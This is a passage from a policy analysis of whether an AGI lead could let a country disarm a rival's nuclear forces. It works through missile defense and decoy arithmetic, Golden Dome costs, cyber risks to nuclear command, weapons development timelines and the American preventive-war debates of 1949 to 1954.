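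| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines at sea in peacetime | At times one | Eight to ten |
| Area to search | About 3 million square kilometers | Tens of millions of square kilometers |
| Main protection at sea | Nearby ships, aircraft and sensors | Quietness and distance |
| Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | 132, mostly in garrison | None |
| Chance of finding every submarine at sea | 90% | 39% |

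It is unclear to pimpale which country would be easier to disarm at sea, because American hunters would have to work in waters that China defends, while Chinese hunters could follow an American submarine with less interference once they had found it. Stefanick's figures suggest that the American fleet is safer. Finding the submarines is the hardest step, and an attacker would have to find more of them over a much larger area. China's defended waters protect its submarines against a long search, but less against satellites, and relying on a single submarine leaves no margin for bad luck.

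China's nuclear forces would be considerably safer in a crisis once it had sent its launchers into hiding and more submarines to sea. But satellites might detect the launchers preparing to leave, and Fetter and Sankaran warn that this could tempt an enemy that thinks war is imminent to attack before they disperse. Washington might also mistake dispersal, China's most useful precaution, for preparation to attack.

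## Can AI improve missile defense or disable nuclear command?

An attacker that missed a submarine or a few mobile launchers could still try to avoid retaliation by shooting down their missiles or by keeping the order to fire from reaching their crews.

### Defense after a first strike

Even a well-executed first strike would probably miss a few missiles, so pimpale argues that missile defense is what makes a disarming strike workable.

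The United States has 44 interceptors meant to protect the whole country from intercontinental missiles, 40 in Alaska and four in California. They have hit the target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, according to *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, a study for the American Physical Society (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose 20 Chinese warheads survived an American first strike and China fired them at American cities. The United States could fire about two interceptors at each. A warhead has a 45 percent chance of escaping each shot and about a 20 percent chance of escaping both, so about four of the 20 would get through. With 80 interceptors, the United States could fire four at each warhead, and about one would get through.

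The table assumes that interceptors succeed or fail independently and that American commanders can recognize every warhead.

| Surviving warheads | Interceptors | Shots at each warhead | Average number getting through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 8 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10 | 44 | 4 | 0.4 | 66% |
| 20 | 44 | 2 | 4 | 1% |
| 20 | 80 | 4 | 0.8 | 43% |
| 86 | 44 | 1 at about half of them | 62 | Almost 0% |

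The same 44 interceptors would be almost useless against 86 warheads but almost perfect against five. To be 99 percent sure of stopping all 20 warheads, the United States would need about ten interceptors for each, or 200 in total. Analysts think China's newest mobile missile can carry up to three warheads, so 20 warheads could come from only seven launchers. Seven is also the average number of launchers left in the earlier example where China had dispersed them but the United States could track them very well.

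### Where an interceptor can hit a missile

A missile's engines burn for three to five minutes after launch, a period called the boost phase. The exhaust is easy to see, and the warheads are still attached, so one hit can destroy them all. But an interceptor based on land, at sea or in the air must usually be fired within about 500 kilometers of the intercept point, and less than a minute after sensors detect the missile's launch. Ships and aircraft outside China could not get that close to missiles fired from deep inland, so interceptors for those missiles would have to be in orbit.

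In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The 44 American interceptors work in this phase. Each releases a small homing craft, called a kill vehicle, that destroys a warhead by colliding with it. The United States has the most time to respond during this phase, but decoys are also most effective then.

The terminal phase begins when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, less than a minute before they explode. Air resistance strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so. An interceptor has so little time that it must be based near the place it defends, and each battery can therefore protect only a small area, such as a city or a command post.

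### Decoys

A metal-coated balloon follows the same path through space as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow the balloon. The country firing the missile can also hide the warhead inside a balloon and release similar empty balloons beside it. All these objects appear as points of light to a kill vehicle's sensors until a few seconds before the collision.

Suppose each of the 20 surviving warheads travels with four decoys that the defense can't distinguish from warheads. The United States then has 44 interceptors for 100 objects. On average, it would fire at about nine of the warheads and destroy about five, so about 15 would get through instead of the four that would without decoys.

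China could also blind the radars that guide the defense. Lamb and colleagues calculate that a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometers would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometers across. The main American tracking radars could not follow objects inside or behind it. A state with only 20 warheads left might think it worth using one this way.

### What the tests show

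Eleven hits in 20 tests is too small a record to give a precise success rate. If the tests were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 77 percent. With two shots at each of 20 warheads, about nine would get through at the low end and about one at the high end.

The tests were also easier than a war would be. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background, and any decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead. The United States has never tested the system against several missiles at once. It has fired two interceptors at the same target only once, and has never fired more than two.

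The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency rejected the physicists' conclusions when the first version of their study appeared in 2022. It pointed to recent successful tests and a favorable assessment by the Pentagon's testing office, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The testing office has since concluded that the system can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

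That conclusion is compatible with much of what Lamb and colleagues found. They examined attacks by one or ten North Korean missiles, and they expect American defenses to remain weak even against those for the next 15 years. They left out China and Russia, whose missiles would be harder to stop. After a disarming strike, China might have no more missiles left than North Korea has, but they would still carry more advanced decoys.

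A shared weakness could make every interceptor fail at once. Suppose China's decoys have a 20 percent chance of defeating all the interceptors, and each interceptor otherwise has a 69 percent chance of hitting, so the average hit rate stays at 55 percent. With four shots at each of 20 warheads, the average number getting through rises to about four, from about one if interceptors fail independently. If the decoys work, all 20 get through, and more interceptors of the same kind would not help.

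Israel's defenses have a better record, but against much easier targets. When Iran attacked in April 2024, Israeli and American interceptors stopped an estimated 60 to 80 percent of the ballistic missiles that stayed on course. The missiles were slower than intercontinental ones, and Iran had given warning. About ten conventional warheads still hit their targets. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that such successes are not evidence that a shield for the whole United States would work. The Union employs the physicist Laura Grego, who co-chaired the American Physical Society study.

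### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a plan to defend the United States against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The program is now called Golden Dome. In September 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, described a more modest start, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing weapons and sensors to defend against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". Decapitation means a surprise attack on a country's leaders. New technologies, such as lasers and other directed-energy weapons, would follow by 2035.

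Golden Dome has so far made more visible progress on software and sensors than on new interceptors. Its first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). In July the Pentagon ordered 36 more missile-tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*, 2026). Twelve companies passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, but flight tests will not begin until 2027.

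Golden Dome's funding is uncertain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but for 2027 the Pentagon requested only $398 million through the regular budget and $17.1 billion through a separate bill that may not pass. In November 2026, Senate appropriators wrote that this approach threatened the program's success. They proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget and demanded an independent cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The program's deputy director said that the lack of a 2027 budget was not delaying work.

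Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that does roughly what Trump ordered. The two figures may describe different systems, because the Pentagon refused to brief the budget office, which then priced its own design.

Space-based interceptors account for about 60 percent of the budget office's total. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that the office's design needs 7,800 of them to engage ten missiles at once. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment nearly all are too far away to reach a missile in its boost phase. Drag from the thin air at that altitude also brings them down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000.

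Even 7,800 orbiting interceptors may be too few to stop ten Chinese missiles. Lamb and colleagues calculate that stopping one North Korean solid-fuel missile would take at least 1,600, because solid fuel burns faster and leaves less time to intercept the missile. China's mobile missiles also use solid fuel. If they burn for about as long as the North Korean missile, 7,800 interceptors could stop about five launched together.

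The budget office concludes that Russia or China could overwhelm its hypothetical system with the missiles they have now. This is reassuring only if those missiles survive. A system that can stop five or ten missiles at a time might stop most of those left after a very successful first strike, particularly if the surviving crews fired them one by one. The satellites overhead change within minutes, so missiles launched an hour apart would face different interceptors.

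### What AI could change

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI could help predict a missile's path, speed up decisions after a launch, and combine data from many sensors to tell warheads from decoys. It might also help engineers find materials for lighter, more agile interceptors.

Better tracking would help most against warheads that maneuver, because older computers can already accurately predict the path of an ordinary warhead coasting through space once radar has measured it.

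AI could make a much larger difference by recognizing decoys. In the example with 20 warheads and 80 decoys, suppose an AI rejected 90 percent of the decoys and kept all the warheads. The 44 interceptors would then have 28 objects to hit, and about six warheads would get through instead of 15. But if the AI also classified one warhead in 20 as a decoy, at least one would get through on average, no matter how many interceptors the United States had.

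Training such an AI would require good data on Chinese decoys, which China has strong reason to hide. Winter-Levy adds that a rival could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data. Even with good data, better software could not tell a balloon with a warhead inside from an empty one if the two looked the same to every sensor, though AI might help engineers build sensors that can.

Cheaper interceptors could matter even more. The budget office expects each space-based interceptor to cost about $22 million and launch to account for less than 5 percent of the total cost, so cheaper rockets alone would save little. Pimpale expects AI to make development and manufacturing cheap enough for a superpower to afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

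At $22 million each, replacing a fifth of the interceptors every year would cost $440 billion annually. If AI cut the price to a tenth, as the Foundation for American Innovation expects for military hardware in general, the annual cost would be $44 billion, close to the $43 billion the Pentagon requested for missile defense in its regular 2026 budget. At 1,600 interceptors for each missile, the constellation could stop about 60 solid-fuel missiles launched together. The plan is affordable if the price falls that far, but that is its most speculative assumption, and building so many satellites would take time.

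### What AI would leave unsolved

China could respond by building more missiles and decoys. A decoy balloon costs far less than an interceptor, so American costs would have to fall much further than Chinese ones for the defense to keep up. But China would have to build the extra missiles and decoys before the war, since it could not replace its losses after a disarming strike.

Missile defense would also still have trouble with some launch locations. American interceptors and radars are best placed against missiles coming over the north, but a submarine could fire from another direction. Surviving crews could also launch together from a small area, where few orbiting interceptors would be within reach. But the crews would have to coordinate after a nuclear attack, possibly with damaged communications.

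Some nuclear weapons would avoid missile defenses. Winter-Levy mentions underwater drones, such as Russia's Poseidon, and small nuclear devices smuggled into a country in advance. These weapons would still have to survive the first strike or escape discovery before it. They protect Russia more than China, which is not known to have anything like Poseidon in service.

China would find it harder to defend itself after striking first. A single American submarine can carry dozens of warheads. If one submarine escaped with 80 warheads, China would need 320 interceptors as good as the American ones to fire four at each warhead, and about three warheads would still get through.

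### Attacks on nuclear command

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including early-warning satellites, radars, command centers and communications links. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts or hit satellites, but it would do little against a bunker 700 meters underground. An attacker may already be able to locate such a bunker but could not destroy it even with a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

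Winter-Levy considers cyberattack both the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command and the hardest to assess. Governments keep secret the design of these networks and any weaknesses they have found in their own or their rivals'. Outsiders can estimate how far sound travels in the sea, but they have no comparable way to estimate how many flaws a secret network contains.

An attacker would also have trouble knowing whether its tool would work. It could not test the tool on the real network, because the test might reveal the tool or look like the start of a nuclear attack. It would have to practice on a model of the network, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence. It would probably need to keep its access to the network for months, and the rival might discover that access or unknowingly remove it in a routine update.

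Redundancy makes an attacker less likely to disable nuclear command completely. If a country has ten independent ways to send a launch order and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all ten is only about 35 percent. Governments use different software and radio frequencies for this reason, and some links may not be digital. But if several links depended on the same component, one flaw could disable them together.

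A cyberattack might still help an attacker by delaying the response. pimpale estimates that missiles fired from submarines near a country's coast could arrive in less than ten minutes, while its leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. With further delay, the country could lose its silo-based missiles. The delay would matter much less for a submarine that can stay hidden for weeks.

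Delaying launch orders could even work against the attacker. Suppose China promptly launched ten of its 20 surviving warheads, and the United States fired 40 of its 44 interceptors at them. If the order reached the other crews a day later, their ten warheads would face only four interceptors. The United States would benefit from the delay only if it used the extra time to find and destroy the remaining launchers, or fired fewer interceptors at first and accepted a greater risk from the early warheads.

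### Retaliation arranged in advance

Some governments have prepared for the possibility that nobody will be left to order retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. A commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the United Kingdom opens the letter, which may contain an instruction to retaliate. An attacker could therefore kill every British leader and cut every link to the submarine without preventing a nuclear response.

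The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system called Perimeter. Winter-Levy describes it as automatic, though by most accounts officers in a protected bunker had to make the final decision.

Both arrangements still depend on weapons surviving, and both carry risks. A British commander who lost contact with London because of a cyberattack might wrongly conclude that the country had been destroyed, although commanders are supposed to look for other evidence first.

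China has not disclosed any comparable arrangement for retaliation. It keeps tight central control over its warheads, so its crews may depend more heavily on orders from Beijing. The best-known examples of prearranged retaliation are therefore weaker evidence about China, the country most likely to fear an American lead in AI. But an attacker could not be sure that China had no secret arrangement.

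### AI that finds software flaws

AI systems became much better at finding software flaws during 2026, which makes cyberattacks on nuclear command more plausible than when this capability was hypothetical. The improvement also helps governments inspect their own systems, and Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

Suppose a command network contains 100 serious flaws, and the attacker's AI and the defender's AI each have a 90 percent chance of finding any one of them. If their results are independent and the defender fixes everything it finds, nine of the flaws the attacker found will remain. If the defender's AI finds 99 percent, about one will remain. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the defender has equally good AI. China has strong models of its own, but pimpale expects Russia to rely on openly available models several years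 behind the best ones.

The defender has an advantage in finding flaws because it can give its AI the complete code and a working copy of the network, while an attacker has to steal them or guess. But fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it. Engineers have to test every change to a nuclear command system carefully, because a faulty repair could block a real order or cause a false alarm. Until the repair is in place, an attacker that had found the same flaw could still use it.

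Success against ordinary software is also limited evidence that an attack on nuclear command would work. A criminal who breaks into one company in a hundred can make money, but an attacker planning a disarming strike has to disable nearly every link to a particular set of crews at a chosen moment. This may not reassure Chinese leaders much, since they cannot be certain that their inspections have found everything. They could respond by adding links that do not depend on software or, at greater risk, by letting more officers launch without an order from Beijing.

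## How long would it take to turn AGI into fielded weapons?

On the day a country reached AGI, it would have the same satellites, submarines and interceptors as the day before. To disarm a rival, it would still have to design better ones, test them, build them in quantity, deploy them and trust them enough to risk its own cities. In the meantime, the rival's deterrent would keep working, and the rival could protect its forces or attack.

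### How long similar programs have taken

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits American weapons programs for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 43 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs took an average of 11 years from their formal start until the first military units could use the equipment. Another 17 that have not reached that point are expected to take more than 12 years.

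| Program | Development began | First available | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia-class missile submarine | 2011 | 2028 (planned) | 17 years |
| Sentinel land-based missile | 2020 | Early 2030s (planned) | At least 10 years |
| US defense against intercontinental missiles | 1996 | 2004 | 8 years |
| Starlink communications satellites | 2015 | 2020 | 5–6 years |

The first Columbia submarine shows how much of a delay can come from how a shipyard is run. Gossrow (2026) reports in *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* that at the pace of early 2026, the remaining work would have taken about four years. The builder then introduced round-the-clock shifts, raised wages and improved the yard, and by November it was working nearly 2.5 times as fast. At that rate, work that would have taken four years at the earlier pace takes about 19 months.

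Sentinel will replace the 400 American missiles now in silos. Engineers plan to launch the first Sentinels from an above-ground pad in 2027 and the first from a silo in 2030. The Air Force considers the missile itself the most mature part of the program. The silos and launch control centers are still being designed, and GAO found that programmers had finished about 18 percent of the software.

American missile defense reached the field quickly once the government decided to deploy it. President George W. Bush gave the order in December 2002, and crews lowered the first interceptor into its silo in July 2004. But the Pentagon saved time by deploying interceptors before it had shown that they worked reliably, and they have hit the target in only 11 of 20 tests. The United States accepted that risk in a defense against a possible North Korean attack, but a government planning to start a nuclear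 war would need proof that its interceptors were reliable.

Starlink is the closest comparison for sensors or interceptors in orbit. SpaceX announced it in January 2015, launched the first 60 operational satellites in May 2019 and opened the service to public testers in October 2020. By September 2023 it had launched about 5,000. SpaceX already had its own rockets, and a communications satellite is easier to build than an interceptor. Still, Starlink shows that a company can put thousands of satellites into orbit within five years of its first large launch.

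### Which stages AGI could shorten

AGI would help most with design, because engineers do most of that work at a desk. It would help less with flight tests, factories and rocket launches. The table divides an imaginary 12-year program into five stages and assumes that AGI makes part of the work in each stage ten times as fast. The figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Years without AGI | Share AGI speeds up | Years with AGI | What still takes time |
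|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 90% | 0.8 | Experiments on materials and sensors |
| Testing | 3 | 40% | 1.9 | Flights, sea trials and repairs after failures |
| Production | 3 | 30% | 2.2 | Factories, machine tools and parts |
| Deployment | 1 | 20% | 0.8 | Rocket launches and crew training |
| Building confidence | 1 | 20% | 0.8 | Practice against real forces |
| Total | 12 | | 6.5 | |

Even if AGI did its share of the work instantly, the program would take 5.9 years. Speeding up one part of a job cannot make the whole job shorter than the parts that stay the same, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. To finish in five years, the country would also have to do the physical work about a third faster, and to finish in two, more than four times as fast. If every physical stage sped up as much as construction of the Columbia submarine did in 2026, the program would take about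 three years, though that shipyard started from an unusually slow pace.

Costs follow a similar pattern. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an AI Frontiers article by Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, breaks down spending at two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent, administration and sales 21 to 22 percent, and making and launching the products the remaining 31 to 51 percent. The article forecasts that costs will fall to a tenth of today's level. If AI eliminated all spending except on making and launching, costs would fall only to between a third and a half of today's level. Reaching a tenth would also require cutting the cost of making and launching by at least two-thirds.

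According to the article, part of that saving should come from suppliers, whose prices also include a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But some of the difference pays for testing, which still requires shaking and freezing the star tracker to see whether it survives.

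### The case for a short lag

In the longer essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that, even without superintelligence, a country could be ready to disarm its rivals two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. Pimpale imagines AI in the mid-2030s that can do most programming and routine office work, and accepts that the need for experiments would eventually limit how much it speeds up research.

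The United States would need an AI lead over China that lasted about as long as its weapons program. Pimpale puts the American lead at about seven months. If it stayed that long, China would have equally good AI for all but the first seven months of a five-year American program and could use it to design countermeasures.

The country with better AI could extend its lead by using that AI to improve its AI faster. The best evidence that AI can speed up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. At that rate, a seven-month lead would represent as much progress as 14 months did before.

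*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The size of the effect is less certain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

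Faster AI research does not mean equally fast weapons research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling Anthropic's overall progress may have required AI to make its researchers about ten times as productive. Extra labor alone gives diminishing returns because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labor and experiments matter equally, and finding improvements three times as fast takes nine times as much labor, then even more as researchers use up the easier ideas.

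In the imaginary weapons program, similarly, doing the desk work ten times as fast shortens the whole program by a little less than half. Weapons engineers may gain even less than AI researchers, because an AI company can run many experiments at once in a data center, while a navy has to send ships and submarines to sea to test a new submarine sensor.

The fastest forecasts depend on AI transforming industry as well as research. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that automated military research will put the United States years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of military progress in less than a decade also relies on robot factories. If robots could build more robots, and their number doubled every year, industrial capacity would grow 32-fold in five years. Three-quarters of that capacity would appear in the last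 two years, so a rival might see little to worry about at first.

Industrial production can expand very quickly when a government prioritizes it. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. But these were mostly familiar kinds of aircraft, and no country has yet mass-produced interceptors for use in orbit. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a very rapid takeoff in AI is highly uncertain but could significantly change calculations about nuclear deterrence.

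### The case for a long lag

Many delays in weapons programs come from how governments buy weapons. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office described American programs as structured to "fail slow". Officials have an incentive to award huge contracts and commit money quickly, before another program gets it, and they often measure success by the amount spent. AGI could write the contracts much faster without changing these incentives.

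New technology adds further delay. The Pentagon's faster procedure for prototypes and urgent purchases is supposed to take no more than five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 relied on immature technology, and such programs often finished without producing anything troops could use. The F-15EX fighter, which began with mature technology, reached full production within five years. Satellites that reliably find submarines would be among the least mature technologies the Pentagon has tried to buy.

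Physical tests can also stop a program for months. The Army's first battery of hypersonic missiles fell more than two years behind schedule, partly because problems in flight tests led the Army and Navy to pause production until a test succeeded. Even if AGI found the fault in an afternoon, the Army would still have to repair the missile and fly it again.

The Center for a New American Security warns that AGI would not automatically bring power, and this applies to fielding weapons too. A government might not own the most capable AI, might not trust its weapon designs, or might prefer to spend the money on economic growth. These obstacles are temporary, but each could use up part of a short lead.

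Peacetime averages probably overstate how long a frightened government would take to field a weapon. The Air Force approved its first Minuteman missiles in February 1958 and had some on alert in silos by October 1962. The first American submarine with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960, about five years after the program began. The Navy saved time by cutting an unfinished attack submarine in two and adding a section for missiles. China has also built 320 new silos since 2020.

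On the other hand, GAO's averages measure the time until the first units have a weapon, and a disarming strike would require nearly all units to have it. The United States took 13 years to go from its first long-range interceptor to 44. Pimpale's lower estimate of two years therefore requires both very good AI and an industrial effort much faster than recent ones. Five years is easier to believe for a government that makes the program its highest priority, because there are precedents from before AI.

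### Software could arrive sooner

AI could give an attacker some new abilities without new factories. It might break into a command network, find submarines in data that sensors already collect, or help existing interceptors recognize decoys. A country could start using such software months after developing it.

Large military software projects can take as long as hardware projects. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new ground control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended canceling it in late 2025. Unlike that system, which had to work every day for many years, a cyberweapon might have to work only once. Its makers could therefore skip much of the paperwork and certification, though they would still need to know that it would succeed.

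Some software is easier to test than hardware. A navy can check a new detection program against its own submarines every day, whereas the United States has averaged less than one test a year of its long-range interceptors since 1999. Cyberweapons are harder to trust because an attacker cannot safely rehearse on the rival's real network. A government could therefore come to trust the detection program much sooner than either a cyberweapon or a new interceptor.

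Software also gives the rival less warning. Chinese satellites can photograph a new American factory, and Chinese radars can track objects the United States puts into orbit, but neither would reveal a better algorithm. Software alone probably could not disarm China, since it cannot destroy a missile or observe places that no sensor covers. Software would be much more dangerous if the United States had already deployed the necessary sensors and weapons for other reasons.

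The Pentagon plans to start launching satellites that track moving vehicles in 2028 and to add new technologies to Golden Dome by 2035. If AGI arrived in 2032, some of the necessary satellites might already be in orbit, so the lag between AGI and fielded weapons would be shorter than the full development time. China might also start to fear for its deterrent before anyone had AGI.

### A five-year attack program and a one-year defense

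Suppose the United States begins a five-year program to track and destroy China's nuclear forces. China needs one year to build decoys and prepare to keep more of its mobile launchers dispersed. The United States launches test satellites after 18 months, and China starts its preparations when it notices them. The decoys are ready two and a half years into the program, just as American factories begin mass production. The United States then has to redesign its system or deploy satellites that the decoys may fool.

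China finishes in time if the delay before it notices the American program, plus the year it needs to respond, is shorter than the program itself. The table varies these assumptions, and all the figures are illustrative.

| American program | China notices after | China is ready after | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 18 months | 2.5 years | 2.5 years early |
| 5 years | 4.5 years | 5.5 years | 6 months late |
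| 2 years | 6 months | 1.5 years | 6 months early |
| 2 years | 18 months | 2.5 years | 6 months late |
| 6 months, software only | Immediately | 1 year | 6 months late |

A secret five-year program can therefore be as dangerous as a visible two-year one. Thousands of satellites would be hard to hide, though Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise them as data centers in space, for example. China could respond sooner by starting to build decoys before it had proof, since they would be useful even if the American program failed.

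Finishing first would not protect China forever. Pimpale expects the country with better AI to find ways around countermeasures faster than its rival can invent them. Suppose American software learns to recognize each new kind of decoy in three months, while China needs a year to build the next kind. China would then be exposed for nine months of every year. But to exploit this, the United States would have to know that its software had succeeded, and China could hide some decoys until a crisis so that the software had no examples to learn from.

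### What the lag means for the timing of war

A long lag makes an attack less urgent. If the United States announced AGI tomorrow, China could still retaliate as well as it can today, and it would have time to see whether the new weapons worked. Many might not work. GAO lists three major American programs that the Pentagon had terminated or might terminate after more than five, seven and 13 years of development. A state that attacked at the start could go to war over a weapon its rival would later have abandoned.

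A slower shift in power also makes a settlement easier to reach. In the earlier example based on Powell's model, AI raised the United States' expected payoff from fighting by 30, more than the surplus of 20 from keeping the peace. If the same shift took five years, it would average 6 a year, well below the surplus, so concessions along the way could keep the peace.

However, nuclear vulnerability may not grow so evenly. In the earlier example with 100 hidden weapons, ten survived on average when the attacker had a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, but usually none survived when the chance was 99.9 percent. China's deterrent might seem secure through four years of American work and fail in the fifth.

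During the lag between AGI and fielded weapons, a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent would still have it. China, for example, could attack American AI projects, or threaten to, while the United States still had to fear nuclear retaliation if it responded too harshly. Once the new weapons worked, China would lose that protection, so a government certain of this outcome would want to act before then.

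China would not know when the United States would finish fielding these weapons. Suppose Chinese leaders accept Pimpale's range and think the United States is equally likely to finish at any time between two and five years. The average is three and a half years, but if they will accept no more than a 10 percent chance of being too late, they have to act within about 28 months. They would therefore have to start their one-year program of decoys within about 16 months. Better intelligence about American progress could let them wait longer.

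Waiting could also make an attack less effective. Pimpale argues that bombing data centers works best before the rival has trained its most capable models, because running an existing model takes much less computing power than training a new one. A later attack might delay the next model, but the rival would still have the current one to design weapons.

An early attack might therefore accomplish more, but the government would have to order it on weaker evidence. In the starting case of the break-even test, an attack halves a 20 percent chance of domination, and the limit on added nuclear risk is 5 percentage points. Suppose that three years later the chance of domination looks like 80 percent, but an attack on data centers would remove only a tenth of it. The limit would then be 4 percentage points, so the attack would be no more attractive despite much stronger evidence.

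The result is different if the lagging state can still stop the hardware. New weapons in orbit would depend on factories, launch sites and satellites, which are easier to see than an algorithm. If attacking them could still halve the danger after three years, the limit would rise to 20 percentage points. The slow physical work that gives the lagging state time to adapt would then also give it targets late in the program, when its fear was greatest. It would have much less reason to attack if it had started building decoys in time and trusted them to work.

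## How did nuclear powers act when they feared losing their deterrent?

Two nuclear powers have faced choices somewhat like the one China might face if an American AI program advanced quickly. Between 1949 and 1954, American officials watched the Soviet Union build weapons that would make America vulnerable to nuclear attack. From 1983, Soviet officials worried that American missile defenses and more accurate American missiles would leave their country unable to retaliate. Neither government attacked, though fear of nuclear retaliation was only part of the reason.

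### The American debate over preventive war

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American analysts had expected. In 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. American planners expected this lead to matter less every year, because a few hundred Soviet bombs could devastate the United States no matter how many bombs the Americans had.

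*NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper drafted under Paul Nitze of the State Department, warned in April 1950 that the situation could be disastrous by 1954. In a passage reproduced by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the paper estimated that 40 to 60 percent of Soviet bombs might reach their targets, so a stockpile of 200 would put about 100 on the United States.

Some Americans wanted to attack before then. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces the idea to before the first Soviet atomic test. In December 1947, a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini urged the government to rethink what counted as aggression, so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Harry Truman should consider the proposal.

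In August 1950 the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. Soon afterward General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. Anderson had long argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force meant to destroy the United States, so destroying that force first would be self-defense.

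The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) that such thinking extended beyond a few outspoken officers, and that worry about the shifting nuclear balance influenced American policy at the highest levels. Officials avoided risks early in the Korean War, when they thought American forces were weak, and became more willing to escalate as rearmament took effect. This suggests that a government can respond to a shrinking lead by bargaining harder while the lead lasts, without starting a war.

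The political scientist Richard Betts reviewed a later Trachtenberg book in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012). He praised Trachtenberg for admitting that his research had changed his mind about how common preventive-war thinking was, but thought he understated the difference between preventive and preemptive war. That difference affects how many people count as advocates of preventive war. Anderson clearly was one, but the Bikini board's wording could also describe preemptive war, an attack on an enemy about to strike.

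### Why Washington rejected it

Nitze's team considered war alongside existing policy, isolation and a rapid build-up. Supporters of war claimed that the free world might never mobilize its resources without a war, which the team called "a powerful argument in the light of history". But the team estimated that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia. It expected a long war to follow, with terrible harm to Western Europe.

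According to Gentile, an earlier military study, the Harmon Report of 1949, found that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not appreciably weaken the public's will and might even strengthen it.

The team also thought that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and would make it hard to build a stable order afterward. It made an exception only for when a Soviet attack was under way or imminent, which would make the American attack preemptive.

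Fear of Soviet nuclear retaliation against American cities played little part in this reasoning. In the break-even test, the added risk of nuclear attack on the United States (r) was small in 1950, but the other costs (K) were enormous, and bombing might not have removed the danger. The decision is therefore weak evidence for nuclear deterrence and better evidence that a government may refuse a preventive war even when its rival has almost no nuclear weapons.

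The United States chose the build-up instead. Truman approved it after North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the defense budget roughly tripled, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, James Graham Wilson's biography of Nitze. By 1954 the American lead had grown to about 1,700 nuclear weapons against about 150 Soviet ones, although American cities had become less safe.

### Eisenhower's reviews

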